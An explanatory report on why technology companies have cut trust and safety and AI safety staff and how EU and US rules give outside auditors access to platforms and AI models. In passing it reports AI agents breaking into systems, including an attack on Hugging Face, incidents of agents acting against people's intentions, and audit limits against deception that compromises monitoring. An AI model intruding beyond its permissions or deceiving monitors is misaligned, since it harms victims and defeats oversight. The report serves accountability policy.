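Many explanations assume that companies single out safety staff. Twitter is a rare case where cuts to these staff can be compared with cuts across the company. Blackwell (2025) reports in *Content Moderation Futures* that Musk cut the workforce by half and the trust and safety team by nearly a third. The people who dealt with abuse therefore lost their jobs at a lower rate than employees overall, but the ethics team lost all but one member in the same round. Twitter's new managers seem to have seen much less need for staff who studied its algorithms than for staff who enforced its rules every day. Outsiders with complaints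 about the algorithms had relied on the ethics team.

The other companies have not given figures that would allow the same calculation. Microsoft said how many people still worked on responsible AI, but not how many it had cut. Twitch referred CNN to a blog post. Meta declined to say which teams its 2023 layoffs affected, and in 2026 it would not tell Reuters which units had taken part in the most drastic planning. Without those numbers, the claim that companies cut safety staff more than other staff rests on individual cases.

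Job advertisements provide weaker evidence. Postings on the job site Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title fell by 70% between January 2022 and January 2023. Technology companies were hiring less for all kinds of jobs by then, so this figure would need to be compared with the fall in other technology postings over the same year. ZipRecruiter, another job site, found that technology-sector postings for "people safety" roles outside cybersecurity fell by about half between October and January.

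Companies also dissolve teams that don't work on safety. On 13 November 2026, according to TrueUp, Musk's AI group closed the 60-person team that worked on Grok's video features. That team was at least twenty times the size of xAI's AI safety team in 2025.

### What the people who do the work say

For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed twenty trust and safety workers and compared their accounts with the industry's layoffs and reorganisations. Participants described lost jobs, restructured teams and narrower responsibilities, and named political pressure and company leaders' changing priorities as major causes. The researchers concluded that trust and safety was losing its identity as a profession because people could no longer count on a career path or a department to belong to.

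In *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025), one participant suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Another said that an unnamed chief executive had to maximise shareholder value and would do the right thing only when it also served that aim. Others still thought the business case for the work was sound, and one called it "a profit enabler".

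Two other studies reached similar conclusions. Blackwell ran design workshops with 33 content moderation professionals from companies and civil society and found chronic underinvestment in user safety. The interview study *Trust and Safety* found that such staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs meaningfully, and that many companies are giving the work a lower priority.

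Workers can reliably report that their team shrank or that managers dropped a project, but not as reliably why, because few of them were present when executives decided. People who chose this career also have reason to think their employers undervalue it. The study was not designed to measure how common the cuts were, and twenty interviews cannot show that.

### Seven explanations

Workers, executives and researchers have proposed seven main causes for these cuts. Most would lead to layoffs, so layoffs alone don't show which cause was responsible. The table lists a sign that would help identify each one.

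| Proposed cause | What should be visible if it is right |
|---|---|
| General cost-cutting | Safety staff lose jobs at about the same rate as colleagues in similar roles, and hiring resumes when money returns |
| Safety as a cost without revenue | Safety staff lose jobs faster than people whose work earns money, even at profitable companies |
| Replacement by AI | The same work continues with fewer people, after software has shown that it can do it |
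| Imitation | A company cuts soon after a prominent rival does, whatever its own finances |
| Political pressure in the United States | Work on disputed speech shrinks, while work on child safety or fraud continues |
| Competition to release | Companies remove people who could delay a launch, shortly before or after one |
| Compliance in place of voluntary work | Staff numbers hold up better than the range of work, which narrows to what the law requires |

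### Money

Cost-cutting explains the first wave well, but the second less well. In the first, companies with too many staff and impatient shareholders cut most kinds of jobs, including safety jobs. By the second, Meta's revenue was growing, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 26% higher than a year before. Its free cash flow that quarter was slightly negative, at minus $2.12 billion, but only because it had chosen to put $34.91 billion into capital spending for AI.

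Roger Lee, who founded Layoffs.fyi, thinks large companies across the industry are spending heavily on AI and cutting elsewhere. These companies account for about 87% of the people laid off in 2026. When companies shift spending this way, safety teams on older products are an obvious place to cut. Jackson suggests that companies may treat their social media platforms as sources of cash and training data for AI, in which case they would pay only for the moderation needed to keep the platforms running.

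Executives may also see safety work as a cost with no return. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told CNN that companies had built up these teams and "all they keep getting is criticized", so chief executives were bound to ask whether the investment was worthwhile. This would explain cuts at profitable companies, which general cost-cutting does not.

Defenders of safety work reply that it pays for itself because advertisers don't want their products next to racist posts, but events since 2022 have weakened that argument. X lost advertisers, users and revenue after Musk's cuts, but Jackson writes that by mid-2025 some advertisers were returning and the company's valuation seemed to be recovering. Meta's share price reached a record after it relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025.

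However, lawsuits can make harm expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to settle lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health, at a cost of up to $18.59 billion. That is about six times what Evercore expected the May layoffs to save. A larger safety team might not have prevented the lawsuits, because leaders can ignore its advice, but the settlement suggests that safety can affect profit. Layoffs save money within months, while the legal costs of harm can take years to arrive, so an executive under pressure this quarter may still prefer to cut.

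### Replacement by AI

Lee said in September 2026 that companies had cited AI as a reason for 33% of the year's cuts, compared with 1% in 2024. Layoffs.fyi attributed 69% of the jobs lost by late October to AI (93,217 of 135,446). The two figures are compatible if Lee was counting rounds of layoffs rather than people, because the largest companies cut the most jobs and cite AI the most. Challenger's percentage for all US industries is lower. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of its December report, attributes 142,393 announced cuts since January to AI, about 21% of the total. Employers attributed slightly more, 155,638, to market and economic conditions.

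All of these figures depend on what employers say or on how a tracker interprets it. Lee said there was little evidence that AI was doing the work of the people laid off in the year's largest AI-related cuts. An employer may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising than that it hired too many people. Andrew Challenger, whose firm compiles the US figures, thinks AI is replacing some jobs, such as programming, while other companies lay off staff in one area and hire for AI in another. Salesforce is a clearer example of replacement, because it went from 9,000 customer service staff to 5,000 after bringing in AI agents.

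Whether AI is replacing safety staff depends on the job. Reviewing posts against written rules is repetitive and easy to measure, and Meta's plan to give most of its content review to AI is a case of replacement, whatever the quality of the results. Replacement by AI cannot explain the first wave of cuts, because Twitter and Microsoft cut their ethics teams before software could have done their work. It also explains little about cuts to the staff outside auditors depend on most, because even if AI summarises an auditor's report, an employee still has to persuade a manager to act on it.

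In June 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account, which shows the risk of replacing support staff too soon. An outsider who noticed such a fault would want to reach a person quickly.

### Copying rivals and racing them

Twitter's cuts may have made it easier for other companies to follow. The director of the Tech Transparency Project, a group that studies online safety, told CNN that "Twitter making the first move provided cover for them". Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that Musk's example inspired Zuckerberg to make smaller, more cautious cuts to moderation at Meta. The timing supports both claims, but the same interest rates and fall in demand affected all these companies within months of each other, and would have produced a similar sequence without any copying.

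Better evidence would be a record of executives discussing what a rival had done. Such a record exists for Project OT. Meta's leaders visited start-ups in Asia, admired how they had organised themselves around AI, and commissioned research into how they worked. Reuters confirmed this through internal documents and people who knew about the trips. Those documents show Meta copying how the start-ups were organised, not cuts to safety staff.

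Another theory is that companies racing to release AI products want fewer people who can slow them down. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, made this argument to CNN in 2023. The timing of Microsoft's cuts is consistent with it, since the company closed its Ethics and Society team about a month after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine. But the team's job was to advise product developers, and it is unclear whether the team could have delayed a launch.

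OpenAI's history suggests that competition can weaken safety work without any job losses. Between GPT-4 and o3, the company cut testers' time from months to days, while Preparedness, the team whose work most resembled theirs, was still in place. Anthropic has faced the same competition and gave METR more access over time, so competition does not force a company to cut its safety staff or keep outsiders away. It probably affects how much time and authority safety staff get more than how many of them there are.

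### Political pressure

For years, Republicans in the United States had accused platforms of censoring conservatives. Jackson describes a campaign of lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats against companies, and considers the accusations poorly supported but effective. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, companies changed course quickly. In January 2025 Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers, reduced automated detection of rule-breaking posts, and said it would move its trust and safety teams from California to Texas.

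The pressure also reached individual employees. Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* reports that the Trump administration restricted H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreigners, for people involved in what it calls censorship. That description could cover many trust and safety staff.

Political pressure would lead companies to cut selectively, whereas financial pressure alone would not. Workers Platformer met at a trade conference in July 2025 said companies had retreated on hate speech and misinformation, but staff were busy with age checks and systems to detect the grooming of children. New child-safety laws would also produce this pattern, so the effects of politics and legal compliance are hard to separate here. Comparing the same company's teams in the United States and the European Union would help, because American politicians are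 pushing against moderation while European law requires it.

This explanation applies to platforms that host people's posts and explains little about laboratories that build models. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI closed its Superalignment team to please Republicans. Where it does apply, auditors may lose help from both companies and academics. Platformer writes that Representative Jim Jordan's hearings discouraged both groups from speaking out.

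### Compliance in place of voluntary work

In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Ezra Waldman argue that companies are turning trust and safety into legal compliance, and that paperwork has replaced broader efforts to make platforms healthy. They dispute the idea that trust and safety is collapsing.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is their main example of a law with this effect. It requires large platforms to assess risks and submit to audits. Companies can meet these requirements by hiring people who can document what a platform does but may never ask whether it could be safer. Platformer adds that companies turned their attention to European rules and could relax in the United States, where they have fewer obligations.

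Jackson is unconvinced. In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025), he points out that the worst recent failures, such as Grok's antisemitic posts, came from companies that seemed unconcerned about consequences, not from companies too absorbed in paperwork. He also notes that social pressure and the threat of regulation lay behind many of the field's earlier achievements, so that work was never entirely voluntary. A worker at a large platform told Platformer that the European law "does not serve to lower the ceiling", meaning that companies remain free to do more than it requires.

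The worker is right about the law, but companies often do only what it requires when money is short. When Zuckerberg announced Meta's 2023 cuts, he promised to keep meeting "all our critical and legal obligations". He made no such promise about voluntary work such as CrowdTangle. Twitter's bias bounty was also voluntary. Managers can defend a job by pointing to a law that requires it, but usually no law required the jobs of staff who helped outsiders.

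Compliance staff will not necessarily help outsiders either, as the researchers whom X refused found out.

Overall, money best explains when companies make cuts, and leaders' opinions of the work best explain which teams they cut. Twitter's financial reason to shed staff in 2022 applied equally to its abuse and ethics teams, but the new management kept most of the abuse team and closed the ethics team.

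### Layoffs, reorganisations and resignations

People leave safety teams in several ways, each with a different effect on outsiders, but news reports often describe any shrinking team as "cut". In its May 2026 restructuring, Meta laid off about 8,000 people and abandoned 6,000 vacancies. It also moved 7,000 people to new groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Together these changes affected about a fifth of Meta's workforce, but a tracker that counts layoffs would record less than half of the total.

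A laid-off employee loses access to the company's systems that day, and outsiders lose whatever that person knew about an unfinished request. After a reorganisation, the employee can in principle still answer messages, but the work may no longer be part of their job, and their new manager has no reason to want it done. CrowdTangle's decline after Facebook reassigned its staff shows how damaging this can be. An abandoned vacancy is the hardest loss to notice because nobody leaves and the company doesn't announce it.

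Resignations can cause a team's closure as well as result from its decline. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after both its leaders had left, and if Jan Leike's complaints were fair, the company had weakened the team well before it officially ended. People who resign can also become more useful to auditors than they were inside the company, as Miles Brundage and Brandon Silverman did.

Some departures are only partly voluntary. Business Today's *October's tech layoff toll crosses 5,000* (2026) reports that Microsoft offered more than 60,000 employees money to leave in October 2026, and that about 3,000 had accepted by early November. Such offers give a company little control over which skills it loses. A team can also stop functioning while its members are still employed. Workers told Platformer in 2025 that some colleagues were doing the minimum in protest and that others had taken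 medical leave for burnout.

### Two job markets

The Trust & Safety Professional Association estimates that more than 100,000 people worldwide work in trust and safety, in jobs from policy and operations to engineering. Meta alone has reported a combined "safety and security" staff of 40,000. The job market for these workers has worsened. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), readers in the profession said they feared being fired if they criticised their employer in public. They also thought no other company would then hire them, because the industry was contracting and the largest platforms had adopted similar policies.

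Specialists in the risks of advanced AI are few and in high demand. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of its Preparedness team at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and it hired someone from Anthropic. Even xAI tried to recruit safety staff in 2026, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research need people with the same skills.

The published headcounts for this group are small and rough. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of about 16 people at OpenAI dates from August 2024, and the figure of two or three at xAI dates from 2025. Microsoft's "hundreds" in 2023 covered a much broader category of responsible AI work. These figures can't be added together, and they are too old to describe 2026.

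How easily an employee can be replaced affects how much they can help an outsider. A researcher with offers from three other organisations can press a manager to let evaluators in, or criticise the company after leaving. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed published an open letter with demands within weeks of losing their jobs. By contrast, Platformer wrote in July 2025 that it had waited more than half a year for any trust and safety leader to object publicly to their company's new policies.

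Harassment is another reason for that silence, besides job prospects. People who moderate political speech receive threats, and Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, was severely harassed after he resigned. Chris Roberts, who leads trust and safety work and wrote to Platformer in a personal capacity, argued that the job can succeed only behind the scenes. That may be true of persuading colleagues, but it means outsiders don't know who is arguing for them or when that person has stopped.

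Hiring in one of these markets does not make up for losses in the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals want people who can measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Those people do not read reports of incitement from Ethiopia, and Meta's civil-society partners still need someone who does.

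## Rules that give auditors access without inside help

An auditor who depends on a helpful employee loses access when that employee leaves. A law can require a company to admit outsiders regardless of who works there, and the European Union now has several such rules. The useful questions about each rule are who gets access, what they may see, who pays, and whether the rule would still work if the company dismissed the staff who normally deal with outsiders.

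| Rule | Applies from | Who gets in | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | 2023, with first reports in late 2024 | an audit firm that the company hires | the company |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | October 2025 | researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | the researchers, for applying and for handling the data |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025, voluntary | evaluators whom the developer selects | mostly the developer |
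| EU AI Act, the Commission's powers over models | August 2026 | the Commission and experts it appoints | mostly the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | no outside auditor | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | no outside auditor | – |

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. These companies must give the auditors access to "all relevant data and premises", answer their questions and refrain from influencing the result, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. An audit firm cannot have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot charge a fee that depends on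 the audit's result.

The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The last two come with recommendations, and the company then has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The company must answer in writing even if no employee presses it to act on the findings, so this requirement partly replaces the help of an inside ally.

In principle, the audit would still go ahead if a company lost its trust and safety team, because Article 41 requires each company to keep a separate compliance function whose tasks include organising the audit. The company must also explain its algorithmic systems to the auditors and tell them which department is responsible for what, according to Eurlexa's reprint of the detailed rules. But the company chooses the audit firm, and the official text on EUR-Lex makes the company responsible for writing the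 independence conditions into the contract and checking that every firm involved meets them.

Hired auditors sometimes contradict their clients. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after Pornhub again refused to verify ages throughout the site. FTI also found that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods worked, although AliExpress rated its own fraud risk as "very low". But the Pornhub result also shows that a company can receive the same bad verdict two years in a row and carry on unless a regulator steps in.

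Auditors also avoided the most disputed subjects. KPMG said it could not assess how TikTok protects minors, meets its transparency duties or handles users' reports of illegal content, because regulators were already investigating those areas. Deloitte left out seven risks at the online marketplace Shein for the same reason. The auditors explain that regulators hold confidential evidence that auditors cannot see, which is a fair reason. But the Commission's case against X took two years to reach a fine, and during a case that long, yearly audits can leave out the subjects that most need checking.

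Comparing one year with the next has also become harder. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram risk assessments, cut their combined length by 45% and changed how it ranks risks. Several other companies changed their scoring. Scott and Jahangir add that none of these documents shows whether users are safe, because they measure companies' compliance with their legal duties.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of very large services under the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). OpenAI will then need a yearly audit, whether or not its safety staff want one. The duties apply to services with users in the EU, so they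 probably do not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Vetted access to internal data

X was fined for shutting researchers out of data that any user can see, but Article 40(4) of the same law also lets them apply, through an online portal, for data that outsiders normally never see. A regulator, not the company, decides whether they qualify, which data the platform must hand over and under what security conditions. This is the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland.

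The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists many kinds of data that researchers may request, including what individual users were shown, the results of tests on new features before launch, and records of changes to moderation systems. Twitter's ethics team needed this kind of material for its 2021 study of political amplification. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request, but commercial interests are no longer an automatic reason to refuse and can only justify a safer way of providing the data.

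Some of the rules provide help that a friendly employee might otherwise have given. The portal lists a dedicated point of contact at each platform, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Platforms must also supply codebooks, changelogs and descriptions of how their systems fit together, and they cannot dictate which software researchers use for their analysis.

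Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi tried the procedure on the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025. Their team of one lawyer and two computer scientists wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They received an answer on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that they failed five of the seven criteria.

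One of the failures was in proving that they were researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but their proof was not in an official language of the authority making the decision. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, then learned that its view was advisory and that Irish law governed the case. The regulator also wanted more information on their independence from commercial interests, their data security, their reasons for requesting that data over that period, and what they would publish. Two of the team had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure, so newcomers would presumably have done worse.

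Goanta and Iamnitchi think data this sensitive deserves strict safeguards, and they don't blame the regulator. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officer from the start. That advice favours large universities, because a small civil-society group of the kind that reports incitement to Meta is unlikely to have any of these staff.

Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and none had obtained any data, though a Commission official said the process was improving. On 19 May, the Commission brought platforms and regulators together to get the first requests moving (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). X's much simpler form for public data drew 151 applications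 in its first two months, while researchers filed fewer than 50 requests across all large platforms in nearly seven months. This suggests that the work of applying puts many researchers off, though some may be waiting for others to test the route first.

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with regulators, also found significant barriers in practice. Researchers also have to request data without knowing what exists. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data to help with this, but the catalogues need not be complete. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that the Commission's Victor Alamercery acknowledged at a meeting in Paris in November 2026 that the platforms themselves produce the data researchers use to study them. He recommended checking it against advertising registers, transparency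 reports and court documents.

The law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer predefined sets of aggregated numbers, which suit some kinds of research much better than others. The Commission may still tighten the wording. It opened an evaluation of the whole Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

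### The EU's rules for AI models

For the models themselves, the EU relies on the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that helps developers show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By signing that chapter, xAI accepted the code's terms on outside evaluators, although it was not in METR's pilot. Meta took part in the pilot without accepting those terms.

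Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks before release. They can skip this test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole while few organisations can do this work, although a developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

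After release, signatories must give some evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically, such as through lawsuits or account bans, against these evaluators for testing in good faith or publishing what they find. Evaluators can rely on this promise without knowing anyone at the company. But the developer picks the evaluators, and by June 2026 the EU had not settled how independent they must be.

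The code also requires developers to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate money, staff, information and computing power, but sets no amounts. Its eighth commitment requires developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management works, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

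The AI Act itself goes further by allowing the Commission, from August 2026, to evaluate a model on its own initiative, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Among the rules in the table aimed at AI models, only this one gives access to outsiders the developer did not choose. The power is only months old, and the experts will still need someone to explain what they are examining.

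### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits.

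Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Neither state's law gives outside auditors any right of access.

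SB 53 does help allies inside AI companies. It forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes much of an in-house safety team. They can report concerns about catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports.

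Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law protects a safety researcher who takes a serious concern to the attorney general but apparently not one who takes it to METR. This matters after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 because Tomek Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. The section also covers a narrow group of employees. Devin Kim, who worked on training tools at xAI, might have fallen outside it even if it had been in force when he lost his job. California's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of employees. New York relies on its general labour law because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

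Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, so a serious incident can fall below the reporting threshold. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, made this point in August about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which were serious events in testing and training but did not pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Proposals for deeper audits

In a paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check companies' safety claims against non-public evidence. They grade audits by how much confidence each one justifies. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

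| Level | Length | What auditors see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weeks to a few months | several versions of a model through an interface, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | months | internal records, samples of logs, and interviews across several departments | $1 million or more | undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
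| 3 | several years | every model, and any system or decision they choose to examine | several million dollars a year | deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | continuous | tamper-evident records, with unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year | methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of the most capable models, and recommend that the leading companies reach the second soon. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. How much auditors depend on in-house staff varies by level. At the first, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, so a careless or understaffed team could unintentionally mislead them. At the third, they can examine whatever concerns them, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit.

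The paper suggests that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. An unanswered email would then count against the company. To enforce this, the paper proposes a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

Gomez and colleagues start with internal auditors, employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Those specialists would not need an ally on the safety team, and they could tell the board if a reorganisation had left nobody in charge of a safeguard. The company pays for the audits and the board decides what they cover,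 which is a weakness if the founder dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work that recognised how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving, founder-led organisations.

A third-party compliance review more narrowly checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is good. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of options. In the lightest, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company acknowledges only that a review took place. In the fullest, specialists also examine monitoring systems and code, and the company publishes a summary.

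Homewood and colleagues are unusually specific about staff. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they never raised with senior managers. Employees may also censor themselves, which seems the more likely outcome at OpenAI since the dismissals. They recommend appointing a dedicated liaison for the reviewers, which would make the inside ally's role official. They also warn that reviews take longer when relevant information is scattered across departments, which is one effect of breaking up a safety team.

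Companies have reason to fear giving reviewers access. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. Logging what reviewers read and limiting what each can open would reduce the danger but slow the review.

Legal protection for good-faith testing would help uninvited auditors most. Brundage and colleagues would grant it only to testers who follow established good practice, and would still let victims of careless testing claim compensation. For the protection to work, company staff would only have to stop the automatic account bans. It would not give auditors access to unreleased models.

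METR's proposal of 28 July 2026 would have companies keep a systematic record of incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions, and have independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. METR's spring report counted 44 such incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder. Investigators would interview staff and run automated searches across the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred there. They might also retrain models without parts of that data to find the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Donors pay for much of this work, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

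The proposal depends on companies agreeing to it, and OpenAI agreed to only part of it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the Hugging Face inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which the manufacturer limits what investigators may examine. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites his call for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested making access compulsory, as it is for air accident investigators, once an incident passes a severity level fixed in advance.

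### Whether a right of entry is enough

Supporters of compulsory access can point to what invited auditors have lost or never received. A company can withdraw anything an inside ally provides. Korbak hosted the Hugging Face investigators in July and had lost his job by October. The Digital Services Act gives outsiders a claim to access that does not depend on inside allies. X did not want to help researchers, yet the Commission built its case on what researchers reported and on its own tests, and made the company promise free access.

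The opposing argument is that a right to see evidence is of little use to auditors who do not know what to ask for. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 supports this. A law giving METR every transcript in the company would have included the record of the break-in, but nobody knew to look for it until Anthropic's own staff came across it. Auditors also cannot use a demand for documents to get what staff know but have never written down.

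Experience under the Digital Services Act gives some support to both sides. Goanta and Iamnitchi's rejected request failed five criteria. A contact at TikTok would have helped only with justifying the data and the period, while the rest concerned paperwork that a lawyer could have fixed. For new applicants, then, the regulator's standards are a bigger obstacle than the lack of a contact at the company. No researcher had received internal data by May 2026, so it was still unknown whether codebooks and change logs are enough to make sense of the data without help.

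The law on public data has a longer record. Several platforms gave qualified researchers free access, but X turned nearly all applicants away. The Commission has provisionally found fault with how TikTok and Meta provide access. A legal right works quickly where the company assigns people to honour it, but at X this was a side task for staff who were told to read the law narrowly.

The argument for legal rights of access is therefore strongest where outsiders know what they want, as with public posts or an advertising database. Unreleased AI models are harder to audit this way because the evidence is spread across millions of transcripts and the memories of a few engineers. METR's most useful discoveries at Anthropic came from staff answering questions. Compulsory access would still improve such audits, because a company could no longer decide which questions were out of scope. But staff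 who are required to answer can keep their answers brief, and no law can make them volunteer that an earlier test was faulty, as Anthropic's staff did.

### Whether any rule protects the team

None of these rules sets a minimum size for an in-house safety team or stops a company from dissolving one. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act comes closest, by requiring a compliance function that is independent of operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources" (text as reprinted by Prighter). The head of that function reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without its approval.

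The protection is limited. The compliance function can consist of a single officer. Only its head has any job security, and the company's own top managers decide whether to approve a removal, so the protection offers little at a company where one owner makes the decisions. It also doesn't cover staff outside the function, so a company could still dismiss an ethics team like Twitter's or reassign the staff of a tool like CrowdTangle.

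The code of practice's commitment to appropriate resources is broader, because it covers everyone a developer makes responsible for managing risk. A regulator could in principle question a drastic cut, but would have to show that the remaining resources were inadequate. SB 53 protects individuals from retaliation for speaking up, but not from a layoff unrelated to what they said, and an employer closing a whole team can usually cite cost.

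Audits could reveal a staffing cut even if they could not prevent it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when there is a material change in the conditions behind them, such as the model version, its safety settings or the way the company releases it. If staffing were also one of these conditions, a reorganisation like OpenAI's in July 2026 would require auditors to check again who was doing the work.
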